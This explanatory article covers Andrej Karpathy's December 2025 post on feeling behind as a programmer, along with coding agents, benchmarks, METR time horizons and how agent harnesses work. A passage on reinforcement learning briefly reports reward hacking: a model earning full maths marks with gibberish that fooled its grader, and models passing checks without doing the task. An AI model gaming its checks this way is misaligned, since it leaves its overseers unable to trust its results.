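# Andrej Karpathy's December 2025 post on never having felt so far behind as a programmer

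## The post, its author and the terms it uses

On Friday 26 December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on the social network X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In six sentences, he said that AI tools were remaking programming, that he could be "10X more powerful" if he combined the past year's tools properly, and that programmers should get to work if they did not want to fall behind. Four days later the industry analyst Mitch Ashley counted over 14 million views and 2,400 comments in *Karpathy's Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint* (2025). *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* preserves an undated copy of the thread that shows 16 million views. X counts a view when the post appears on someone's screen, so both figures give only a loose idea of how many people read it.

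People who quote the first sentence often change it. Business Insider's *The guy who coined 'vibe coding' ...* has "never felt more behind" in its headline, and later interviewers used that wording. Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), a newsletter item, reprinted the whole post correctly but used "left behind" in its headline. Karpathy later posted the "more behind" wording himself in *Sequoia Ascent 2026* (2026), a summary of one of his talks that he had a model write. The differences are slight, though "left behind" implies that other people have moved ahead, and Karpathy's original sentence mentions nobody else.

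### Karpathy before the post

Karpathy was born in Bratislava in 1986 and took his doctorate at Stanford in 2015, with a thesis on connecting images and natural language. He wrote and taught the university's first course on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks. The course grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. He was a founding member of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and ran AI at the carmaker Tesla from 2017 to 2022, where he directed computer vision for its Autopilot driving system. He returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left a year later to start an education company, Eureka Labs, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Its first product was a course on language models. He was still running Eureka Labs when he wrote the post in December 2025, and he moved to Anthropic, which makes the coding tool Claude Code, in May 2026. He therefore had no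 employer's coding tool to promote when he wrote the post, but he taught AI for a living and stood to gain if people decided they needed to learn it.

The admission was news because readers could reasonably wonder how other programmers were doing if Karpathy could not keep up. Business Insider opened its story by saying that he "has long been ahead", and pointed to his work at OpenAI and Tesla. He had also coined the most famous name for the new way of programming, "vibe coding", in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026) defines the term as building software by telling a model what to make without looking at the code it writes. The Collins Dictionary made it word of the year.

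The post also marked a quick change of mind. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, an essay published within a day of the post, compared it with an October interview in which Karpathy had said that the models were "not there". Quartz reported that same month that he had written his project nanochat by hand because the agents he tried did not work well enough. Still, one person's sense of being behind is weak evidence about a profession. An expert may feel it more strongly than a beginner because the expert sees more of what there is to learn.

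### The terms

Karpathy was writing for people who already use these tools, and he defined nothing.

A large language model, or model for short, is a neural network trained on text and code that produces text in response to text. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example that a model given the words "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly supply "mat". A program is text too, so a model that can continue a sentence can also continue a program. On its own, though, a model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or run the program it has just written to see whether it works.

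Most programmers write in a code editor. An integrated development environment, or IDE, is an editor that can also search the project, mark mistakes during typing, run the program and pause it partway through for inspection. Autocomplete adds a model that suggests the next few lines as the programmer types. The programmer can accept them, change them or keep typing, and so controls every edit.

A coding agent takes over more of the job. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. The programmer describes the fault in ordinary English. The agent then finds and reads the payment code, writes a small test that reproduces the double charge, runs it, changes the code and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the agent uses the error message to try again. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, says agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action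 the model can call for, such as reading a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into three overlapping phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Unlike autocomplete, an agent checks the results of its own edits and can correct some of its errors before a person looks.

The model in that loop only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which programmers call the harness, does the rest. When the model writes a request to run a test, the harness runs it, perhaps after asking the programmer for permission, and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Willison describes the whole coding agent as a harness for a model, while Anthropic distinguishes the harness from the model and uses the term for the tools, the environment in which commands run and the management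 of context. Anthropic's usage is more useful here because a company can improve either one without changing the other.

Context is the text available to a model at one moment, including its instructions, the files it has opened, and the steps it has taken and their results. Context has a maximum length, and when a long task fills it, the harness has to shorten or discard some of the text. If an important file is missing from the context, the model's output may rest on a wrong guess about what the file contains. Much of what Karpathy felt he had yet to learn is how to get the right text into the context at the right time.

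An agent usually submits finished work as a pull request, or PR, which is a set of changes to be reviewed before it joins the main program. People have started to count pull requests as a measure of output. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, replied to Karpathy that a model had written around 200 of his pull requests in a month during which he never opened an IDE. The count is a rough measure, since a pull request may change one line or several thousand, and *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* noted that many of Cherny's were probably small.

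### The post, sentence by sentence

After the opening confession, Karpathy wrote that the profession was "being dramatically refactored". Refactoring a program means reorganising its code without changing what it does, so the metaphor suggests that the profession still makes software but divides the work differently. His reason was that the programmer's own contributions had become "increasingly sparse and between". Business Insider took this to mean that each programmer writes fewer lines of code. On that reading, which is the natural one, the post's first factual claim is that programmers write less of the code directly.

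In the third sentence, Karpathy wrote that he had "a sense" that he could be ten times more powerful if he could "properly string together" what had become available in about a year. The gain would not require a better model. Failing to get it felt "decidedly like skill issue". "Skill issue" is a video-game taunt for players who lose and blame the game, which Karpathy applied to himself.

The next sentence is the longest, at over a third of the whole post, and describes a "new programmable layer of abstraction to master". Programmers have been adding such layers since the 1950s. A processor executes numerical instructions. Programming languages let people write something closer to algebra or English, which a compiler translates, and libraries of ready-made code let them skip whole tasks. Each layer spares its users most of the detail underneath. Karpathy put agents in a new layer above these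 and named sixteen things that belong to it, including subagents, permissions, hooks and slash commands. He added that programmers still had to master the usual layers below.

In his account, this layer differs from the others because programmers are working with models, which he called "fundamentally stochastic, fallible, unintelligible and changing entities". Stochastic means that chance affects the output, so the same request can produce different programs at different times. A compiler is supposed to turn the same source code into a program with the same behaviour every time, and programmers rely on this without thinking about it. With patience, they can also find out why a conventional program did what it did, but nobody can tell why a model produced a given output by reading the billions of numbers inside it. A new version of a model may also arrive before users have learned how the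 old one behaves.

In the fifth sentence, Karpathy compares all this to a "powerful alien tool" that came with no manual, and its effect on the profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. The part about the manual isn't literally true, since Anthropic publishes long documentation for Claude Code, but a list of commands does not tell a programmer which tasks the model will get right, and Karpathy lacked that knowledge. In a reply to Cherny he described a device that mostly "shoots pellets", sometimes misfires and once in a while emits a laser beam that melts the problem. If that was his experience, the tenfold figure describes good moments that he hoped to make regular, not his average at the time.

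Karpathy ended the post by telling readers, "Roll up your sleeves to not fall behind." This implies that those who do not put in the work will fall behind. Two days later, Business Today (2025) made that claim explicit as a warning to engineers who are slow to adapt.

### What "10X" compares

Programmers would have recognised "10X" from the "10x engineer", a programmer ten times as productive as another. The idea goes back to an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant published in 1968. They were testing whether people program better online or offline, but the differences between individuals drew more attention. Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development* reports that among professionals with an average of seven years' experience, the slowest took about 20 times as long as the fastest to write the initial code and over 25 times as long to debug it. Frederick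 Brooks discussed the finding in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975, in a passage that Gergely's *The "10x engineer"* describes as one of the earliest statements of the idea. Brooks rounded the ratio to 10:1 and proposed building a team of nine helpers around each outstanding programmer.

Sources disagree about the evidence for a tenfold gap between programmers. The 1968 experiment mixed people working in low-level and high-level languages. Construx, a training firm that sells a course with "10x" in its name, holds that a tenfold gap remains after correcting for this and that later studies confirm it. Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, reanalysed the 1968 data, comparing only people who had done the same task in the same environment, in groups of four or five. The slowest then needed about four times the effort of the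 fastest. In Jørgensen's own four data sets, the better half of the developers were on average 2.44 times as productive as the other half, and about 30% of the variance came from the same person doing better on one task than on another. Jørgensen also explains that a best-to-worst ratio is a poor statistic because it grows when more people are tested or the task is harder. A post in Communications of the ACM argued that there is little reason to believe in the tenfold programmer.

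Karpathy's figure compares one person with himself, not two people as the old ratio does, so the dispute over 10x engineers neither supports nor undermines it. Jørgensen's warning still applies, because a ratio taken from someone's best afternoon will be higher than one taken from a year. Karpathy already used autocomplete and, for some kinds of code, agents, so he meant ten times more powerful than he was with those tools. An experiment that compares programmers who have AI tools with programmers who have none doesn't measure that gain.

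"Powerful" is vaguer still. It could refer to speed, so that a ten-hour task takes one hour, or to output, so that a programmer finishes ten times as much work in a year. A tenfold rise in output is far harder to reach because programmers do much besides writing code. If coding takes up a share *p* of the working week and tools make it *s* times as fast, total output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If coding fills half the week and becomes ten times as fast, output rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding would raise output tenfold only if coding had filled 90% of the week, unless the tools also sped up the meetings, reviews and decisions that fill the rest.

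Measuring output also requires a unit, and the traditional ones suit agents badly. Construx compares two spreadsheet programs from about 1990 by lines of code per year of staff time, roughly 13,000 for Microsoft Excel and 1,500 for Lotus 1-2-3. An agent can produce 13,000 lines in an afternoon, but that wouldn't be equivalent to a year's work on Excel. Gergely adds that a fast developer may be leaving code that several colleagues will struggle to change later, in which case their extra work offsets part of the developer's gain.

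Or Karpathy may have meant that the tools let him take on projects he would never have started otherwise, because they use languages he does not know or are too minor to justify a week's work. That may be the most valuable gain for someone who works alone, as researchers and teachers often do. It is also the hardest to express as a multiple, because the amount of such work done before was zero.

### What would count against the claims

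Only the opening sentence purely reports a feeling, which nobody can refute. Karpathy uses "I have a sense" and "feels decidedly like" to soften his claims about the tenfold gain and about skill, but evidence can still support or undermine the core of each claim.

The easiest claim to check is that programmers write less of the code directly. Company records and the histories of public projects would be evidence against it if they showed that the share of code typed by hand had held steady, or that people were rewriting most of what the models gave them. But the claim is only about who writes the code, and a programmer who writes few lines can still make most of the important decisions. In the discussion under *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a software engineer who typed perhaps 1% of their code by hand reported still having to choose the architecture and stop the model from taking shortcuts.

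If skilled people practised for months with the tools of December 2025 and still came nowhere near a tenfold gain, that would count against Karpathy's claim. This is hard to test because the tools kept changing. A programmer who was much faster by the summer of 2026 might have been using the old tools better or using new ones, and only better use of the old tools would support the claim. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* took its title from this part of the post. A coding overhang is the improvement that existing tools already allow but that users have not yet learned to achieve.

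Whether the shortfall is the user's fault depends on why some people gain much more than others. "Skill issue" would be the wrong diagnosis if practice and training made no difference, or if the time went on waiting for colleagues to review code or repairing errors that no prompt could have prevented. One commenter under the same essay agreed with Karpathy about the overhang but put much of the blame on harnesses that could be far better and on organisations whose routines predate agents. Karpathy's own text also weakens the diagnosis, because it describes a tool that is unintelligible, keeps changing and has no manual, and it is hard to fault people for mishandling such a tool.

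The parts of the new layer are already in the products, but it is debatable whether programmers need to master them. If programmers who kept the default settings did as well as those who spent weeks setting up subagents and hooks, mastering the items on Karpathy's list would be optional. The same would be true if the companies kept building the hard parts into the harness, so that a trick worth knowing in December was automatic by June.

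Karpathy's warning about falling behind is a prediction, so it could only be tested over time. He also didn't specify what programmers would be behind. The programmer Manrubia (2025), in *Back to the starting line*, asked "Behind whom?" and thought the tools had sent everyone back to the start together. A programmer can be behind colleagues, behind what employers ask for, or behind what the tools would allow. Karpathy's third sentence suggests he meant the last of these for himself, but his closing line makes most sense as a claim about the other two. That claim would be wrong if people who took up agents in mid-2026 caught up within a few weeks with those who had started at Christmas. It would gain support if the early starters kept a lead in output, pay or employment after the latecomers had had time to learn.

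## What changed between February and December 2025

In February, June and October 2025, Karpathy publicly described how he programmed with AI. These accounts show fairly closely when he changed his mind. In October, about ten weeks before the December post, he still preferred autocomplete to agents for most of his own code.

### February: vibe coding

On 2 February Karpathy posted on X about "a new kind of coding", which he called vibe coding. He dictated requests to Composer, a feature of the code editor Cursor that he used with Anthropic's Sonnet model. Some requests were as small as halving the padding on a sidebar. He accepted every change without reading the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and he pasted error messages back in without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He wrote that the code "grows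 beyond my usual comprehension".

He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", which nobody depends on or has to maintain. People soon stretched the term to cover all programming with AI, and in March the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Willison reserved the term for software whose author has not reviewed the code. By that definition, a professional who reads and tests an agent's work is not vibe coding, however little of it they typed. His rule for serious work was to commit nothing he could not explain to somebody else. The February post is good evidence that models could already write small working programs, but the December post was about the whole profession, where programs have to keep working and other people have to change them.

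On 24 February, Anthropic released Claude Code, the second item in its announcement of a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *2025*, a review written on the last day of the year, Willison (2025) called the release the most impactful event of 2025.

### June: Software 3.0

In a June talk to students at a startup school in San Francisco, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy (2025) divided software into three kinds, and illustrated them with a program that classifies text as favourable or unfavourable. In Software 1.0 a programmer writes the rules in a language such as Python. In Software 2.0 the programmer collects examples, and an optimiser uses them to set the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output. In Software 3.0 the programmer writes an instruction in English, perhaps with a few examples, and gives it to an existing large language model, so that the prompt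 serves as the program.

At Tesla, Karpathy had seen one kind of software displace another. Engineers had written C++ code to combine the images from a car's cameras, and they deleted much of it as the neural network took over the job. He expected Software 3.0 to spread in the same way, but he told the students to become fluent in all three kinds because each has its advantages. In the December post, he similarly describes a new layer that programmers must master in addition to the old ones.

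His practical advice in June was much more cautious than the theory. The model generates code and a person verifies it, so the speed of the work depends on both steps. An agent could produce a 1,000-line change instantly, but he remained the bottleneck because he still had to check it for bugs and security holes. He therefore worked in small steps and told the audience to keep the AI "on the leash". He also praised what he called the autonomy slider. In Cursor, depending on the difficulty of the task, a user can have the model complete a line, change a selected passage, change a file, or work across the whole project.

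He gave two reasons for the caution. The first was his experience building MenuGen, a vibe-coded web app that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. He had a demonstration running on his laptop within a few hours. But the model had sped up only the coding, and he spent another week adding logins, payments and a public web address, mostly by clicking through other companies' web pages.

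The other was self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend at Waymo took him on a 30-minute drive around Palo Alto with no interventions, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later engineers were still working on it. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, records that Karpathy described a demo as "works.any()", meaning it has to succeed in some case, and a product as "works.all()", meaning it has to succeed in every case. When people called 2025 the year of agents, he answered that this was the decade of agents.

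### October: the Patel interview and nanochat

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy to defend that phrase in an October interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy judged agents by the standard of an employee or an intern and said they "just don't work". They lacked intelligence, handled images and computer interfaces poorly, and could not remember what a user told them from one session to the next. He thought all these problems were solvable. His ten-year estimate came from intuition, formed over about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong. But he had also said at the start of the interview that he used Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive.

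Karpathy described three groups of people who write code: those who refuse all help from models, those who use autocomplete, and those who hand the task to an agent. He placed himself in the middle group and called autocomplete "my sweet spot". Part of his reason was that he could show the model where the code should go and roughly what it was by going to that place and typing the first few letters, which is faster than explaining the same thing to an agent in English.

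Karpathy had just released nanochat, a codebase of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. It had taken him a little over a month, and agents had been little use. His main example was the code for training on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor computes its own corrections to the model, called gradients, and the program has to combine them. Most programmers use a standard PyTorch component for this. Karpathy had written his own routine, but the models kept suggesting the standard component. They also filled the code with precautions against errors he had deliberately ruled out, and called functions that PyTorch had retired. In a post that Futurism quoted, he called nanochat "basically entirely hand-written" and the agents "net unhelpful", and suspected the project was too unlike the code in their training data.

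Karpathy told Patel about some exceptions to "basically entirely." He partly vibe coded the report that nanochat generates, because it was routine code and nothing else depended on it. He also had agents help him rewrite the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. The new version was in Rust, a language he was fairly new to, but he felt safe because he completely understood the Python version and had tests to check the new one against. For harder questions, he sometimes pasted the whole codebase into GPT-5 Pro, waited 20 minutes and got answers that he called surprisingly good compared with a year earlier.

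So his October view was mixed. The remark people repeated, "It's slop", came in a complaint that the industry was pretending the models were amazing, perhaps to raise money. Nanochat was also a hard test for an agent because it was unusual code, written to a strict personal style by someone who knew exactly what he wanted. A programmer adding a routine page to an online shop could have had a much better experience with the same model.

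### The November releases

OpenAI released several GPT-5.1 models in November, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The usual benchmark for comparing such models was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets the project and a description of the problem, changes the code, and succeeds if the project's tests then pass.

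Opus 4.5 solved 80.9%. HackerNoon gives 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September, and 74.5% for Opus 4.1. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* gives 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reports that no model had passed 80% before. Opus 4.5 therefore scored 3.7 points higher than Sonnet 4.5, which is about 18 more problems out of 500. The failure rate fell from 22.8% to 19.1%, a drop of about a sixth.

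Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 the two-hour engineering exam it sets for job applicants. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI*, the model scored higher than any human candidate ever had. But such an exam tests short, well-defined problems, whereas Karpathy had trouble using models on nanochat because they did not grasp the assumptions behind an existing codebase.

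### Training on tasks that a computer can check

On 19 December 2025, a week before he wrote that he felt behind, Karpathy explained the year's progress in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Until 2025, he wrote, companies trained a model in three stages. It learned to continue text from the internet, then to imitate example answers, then to produce answers people preferred. In 2025 they added a long fourth stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. He credited most of the year's gains to this stage, since the models stayed about the same size while the training runs grew much longer.

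When this method is applied to programming, the model can receive a project with a bug and make many separate attempts to fix it. Ordinary software runs the tests on each attempt and scores it 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely. In one common version, each attempt counts in proportion to its score minus the average score. If 3 attempts out of 100 pass, the average is 0.03, so each success counts for +0.97 and each failure for −0.03. Over many thousands of tasks, the habits that lead to passing tests become more frequent, without anyone having to specify them. According to Karpathy, models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back when something failed.

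Willison found that the main benefit of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, was that they could operate tools. When such a model debugs a program, it can start from an error message and trace the fault through several layers of code. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert likewise attributes a massive improvement in performance from late 2024 onwards to reasoning models and the extra computation they use while answering. He adds that these models still rely heavily on training from human preferences.

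Code suits the method because a computer can easily check the result as often as necessary. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an essay is good. A second model can grade the essay, but the model in training then learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Karpathy told Patel about a model whose mathematics scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the grading model gave full marks.

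He offered Patel other reasons why coding came first. Programs are text, the internet holds a great deal of code, and programmers had already built terminals, editors and diffs that an agent can use. Slide decks have no ready-made equivalent of a diff to show what an agent changed. Patel doubted that this explained enough, because models also disappointed him at text-only work, such as choosing clips from a transcript. A friend of his had tried many ways to get models to write good flashcards and failed. Karpathy admitted that he had no very good answer. The difficulty of checking results would explain Patel's examples better than text does, since no test can distinguish a good flashcard from a dull one.

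The method has weaknesses even for code. The score arrives only at the end and applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces the mistakes in a successful attempt along with the correct steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test. A repair can pass all of them and still be bloated or ignore the project's conventions, which were Karpathy's complaints about the agents on nanochat. In his December review he described the rewards as impossible to game, but models sometimes find ways to pass a check without doing the task.

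This is an informed account of the whole industry's year by someone who no longer worked at one of the big laboratories, but it doesn't identify what made Opus 4.5 better than its predecessor.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon to measure how large a job a model can handle, which SWE-bench scores do not show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. When an agent completes a task, it is usually much faster than the expert, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for five hours.

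METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that software can score. It pays skilled people to do most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and for the rest it relies mainly on estimates. Each model then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

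where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The two numbers to estimate are *h*, the 50% horizon, and *β*, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

In December 2025, METR's first estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published. The table compares Opus 4.5 with three earlier models. The SWE-bench scores come from the release coverage, and the time horizons come from METR's original set of 170 tasks.

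| Model | Release in 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 74.5% | 114 | 56–215 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 77.2% | 122 | 59–252 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 77.9% | 173 | 81–411 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 80.9% | 289 | 110–1,268 |

The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over twenty. The collection held only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to establish where the model would start to fail. In January METR (2026) repeated the estimate with 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, and got 320 minutes with an interval of 170 to 729. Human experts had completed and timed only five of the 31. One of the original method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements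 in March 2026. The evidence supports an estimate no more precise than "about five hours".

Few people would hand over work to a tool that fails half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that at 80% success the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Putting both horizons into the formula gives a *β* of about 0.58, so the odds of failure rise by only half each time the task doubles in length. On this measure, Opus 4.5 had improved at long tasks but had not become more reliable at short ones. However, METR warns against relying on the 80% figure. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately, and a model that does better on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short ones.

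The tasks are also more self-contained than ordinary work, and the people timed on them were new to each problem, so METR compares the results to what a new hire or a freelancer could do. Karpathy knew nanochat thoroughly, so an agent would have had to do much better than a newcomer to be useful to him. Benchmarks of this kind also resemble the exercises companies train models on, because anything a computer can score can become a training task. Karpathy wrote in December that he had lost trust in benchmarks for this reason, which is a good reason to check the numbers against the experience of people who used the models.

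### From constant correction to daily use

Willison (2026) gives the fullest such account in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, published on the first anniversary of Opus 4.5. Before that model came out, he had to correct Claude Code so often that he could not tell whether it saved him time. Opus 4.5 was the first model he used in Claude Code whose default result was generally right, and for most of his daily problems, using it was clearly faster than working alone. The GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on Codex. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls Opus 4.5 and the GPT-5.1 models incremental improvements that happened to cross "an invisible line" between agents that often made mistakes and agents he could rely on day to day.

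An invented example shows how a small improvement can do this. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20. If the agent fails, it takes the programmer another 30 minutes to find out why, and then the task still has to be done by hand. The agent has to get ten steps right. If it succeeds at each step 93% of the time, it finishes the whole task 48% of the time, and the programmer spends 66 minutes on average, which is longer than working by hand. At 97% per step, it finishes 74% of the time and the average falls to 44 minutes, about a quarter less than working by hand. Real agents can detect and fix some of their own errors, so the steps are not independent, but small gains still build up over a long task.

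This also helps explain why people disagreed so much about the same models. Someone with routine tasks and quick checks could have crossed the line months before someone like Karpathy, who had to undo what the agent did on nanochat.

The timing of the releases also helped, because they came a few weeks before the December holidays, when many programmers had time to experiment. Willison and many others spent December tinkering with the new models, and by January they were ready to use the models for real work. Karpathy posted during this period, on the day after Christmas. According to Willison, though, Anthropic credited Claude Code with $1 billion in annualised revenue as of 2 December, so many people were already paying for it before the holidays.

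### Models, harnesses and users

A rival explanation, with a fair amount of evidence behind it, is that the models changed less than the software around them and the people using them. Claude Code was already nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out. Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports that at a medium setting the new model matched Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench with 76% fewer output tokens. Some users may have noticed Opus in December mainly because they could now afford to run it all day.

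Karpathy gave the harness much of the credit. In his December review he called Claude Code the first convincing example of an agent, and praised it for running on the user's computer, with the user's files and settings. He thought OpenAI was wrong to concentrate on agents that run in the cloud.

The sharp break Willison describes in November is also partly a judgement made in hindsight. At the end of 2025 he named the February release of Claude Code, not the November models, as the event of the year, and wrote that he had been using the web version almost every day since October, a month before Opus 4.5 came out. A year later he recalled that Claude Code had not been reliable enough to be his main tool until Opus 4.5. Both accounts can be true if he used the web version for side projects and did his main work himself.

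METR ran the same models on the same tasks in two harnesses, its own Vivaria and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which allows a rough test of how much the model and the harness each matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with Claude Code in February, had a horizon of 56 minutes in Vivaria and 59 in Inspect. Opus 4.5, released in November, had a horizon of 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. The harness made little difference for either model, but the newer model's horizon was about five times as long in both harnesses. The gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 is less certain, because the horizon rose from 122 to 289 minutes in Vivaria but only from 164 to 270 in Inspect, and the intervals overlap widely.

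The models improved a great deal over the year, and changes in users can't explain this because the tests involve no users. But the comparison cannot show that harnesses mattered little in practice. Both harnesses compared were built for research, and the difference between them doesn't represent the difference between Claude Code in February and in December, or between a beginner and someone with six months' practice. Most likely, better models made the change possible, while the lower price, the maturing harnesses and the free time in December determined when people noticed.

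Karpathy probably also changed his mind partly because he had different projects in view. In October he was judging agents by their work on nanochat, but by December he was thinking of quick apps he had vibe coded during the year because he wanted them to exist, and of whole programs he had generated to find a single bug and then thrown away. Agents had been good at that sort of work for some time. He also wrote in the December review that the industry had not realised "anywhere near 10% of their potential even at present capability". In his post a week later, he made the same tenfold claim about himself.

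In the December post, Karpathy describes tools that had become available over about a year and blames his own lack of skill for not getting more out of them. But if agents became dependable enough for everyday work only with the November models, he had not had long to fall behind, since Opus 4.5 had been available to him for only 32 days. Practice in the spring would have taught him the harness and some general habits, but also workarounds for faults that the newer models no longer had.

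## The tools the post lists and how they work together

Karpathy's list of sixteen items mixes whole programs with files, settings and technical standards, so the list alone explains little. The items make more sense as parts of one loop, in which a program called a harness sends text to a model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Claude Code is the natural example because its features closely match Karpathy's vocabulary, but other harnesses work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such a loop as the core of OpenAI's Codex.

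### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the sequence for Claude Code:

1. The harness assembles the context. It includes standing instructions from the harness's makers, descriptions of the available tools, the project's own instruction files, the conversation so far and the programmer's request.
2. The model receives the context and produces text, which may contain an answer, requests to use tools, or both.
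3. The harness checks each request against the programmer's permission settings. If they allow the action, the harness runs the tool. If they don't, it writes a refusal where the result would have gone, and the model usually tries another approach.
4. The harness adds the result to the context.
5. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

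In Anthropic's example, the model takes four turns to repair a login file with three failing tests. It runs the tests, reads the relevant files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports the fix. Larger jobs can take dozens of tool calls.

The model keeps no record between turns, so anything it seems to remember is text that the harness has sent again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, even if the work is unfinished. This can happen when the model wrongly concludes that a bug is gone. Programmers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but both caps are off by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents.

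Some harnesses give the model less control. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found that the user determines the next step in Aider, the harness in AutoCodeRover, and the model in OpenHands.

### What the model sees

Prompts are instructions. The programmer types one, the harness's makers supply a longer one that the programmer rarely sees, and each subagent gets its own.

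The context starts with these prompts and grows with every step, and one long log can take up thousands of tokens. When the context is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The summary keeps the requests and the key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, such as one never to change the structure of the database.

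Memory files protect against this loss. The programmer writes a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session and includes in every request to the model. A typical entry gives the command that runs the tests. The model also saves its own notes, for example on the programmer's preferences, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them.

Because a memory file takes up space in every request, Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* recommends keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines. Longer material can go into a skill, a set of written instructions for one kind of job, such as releasing a new version. The harness gives the model a short description of each skill and loads the rest only when a task needs it.

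Anthropic warns that adding too much material creates noise, which may make the model lose track of a project's conventions or miss the right skill. It advises adding a rule to CLAUDE.md once the model has got something wrong twice, and writing a skill when the programmer pastes in the same procedure for the third time. A programmer who follows this advice can start without mastering the whole list.

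### What the agent can do

Claude Code's built-in tools read, edit and create files, search the project, run commands and search the web. The command tool can do the most, because it can do anything the programmer could do from a terminal. Harnesses differ a lot in how many tools they offer. *Inside the Scaffold* counted none in Aider and 35 in SWE-agent.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect an agent to an outside service such as a database or a team's chat. A program called an MCP server lists the operations it offers, and the harness presents them to the model as extra tools. The tools' descriptions take up context, and those from several large servers can use much of it before any work begins. By late 2026 Claude Code sent only the tools' names at first and loaded a full description when the model needed it.

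LSP, the Language Server Protocol, gives editors and agents exact facts about code. If a project contains three functions called `save`, a text search finds every appearance of the word, but a language server analyses the program's structure and can report which function each appearance refers to. It also reports type errors after an edit, such as a name where the code requires a number, so the model can correct them before anyone runs the program.

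Plugins bundle skills, hooks, subagents and MCP servers into one package, so a team can install a setup that one member has worked out. Each part works as it would on its own.

### What limits the agent

Permissions are rules about particular actions. A programmer might let the agent run tests without asking, make it ask before publishing code, and forbid it to read a file of passwords. Modes determine what happens to actions that no rule covers. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs most commands. In another mode, it edits files without asking but still asks before running most commands. In plan mode, it can explore the project and propose changes but doesn't edit the source files. In bypass mode, it runs almost everything without asking, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only on isolated machines. Rules that forbid an action apply in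 every mode.

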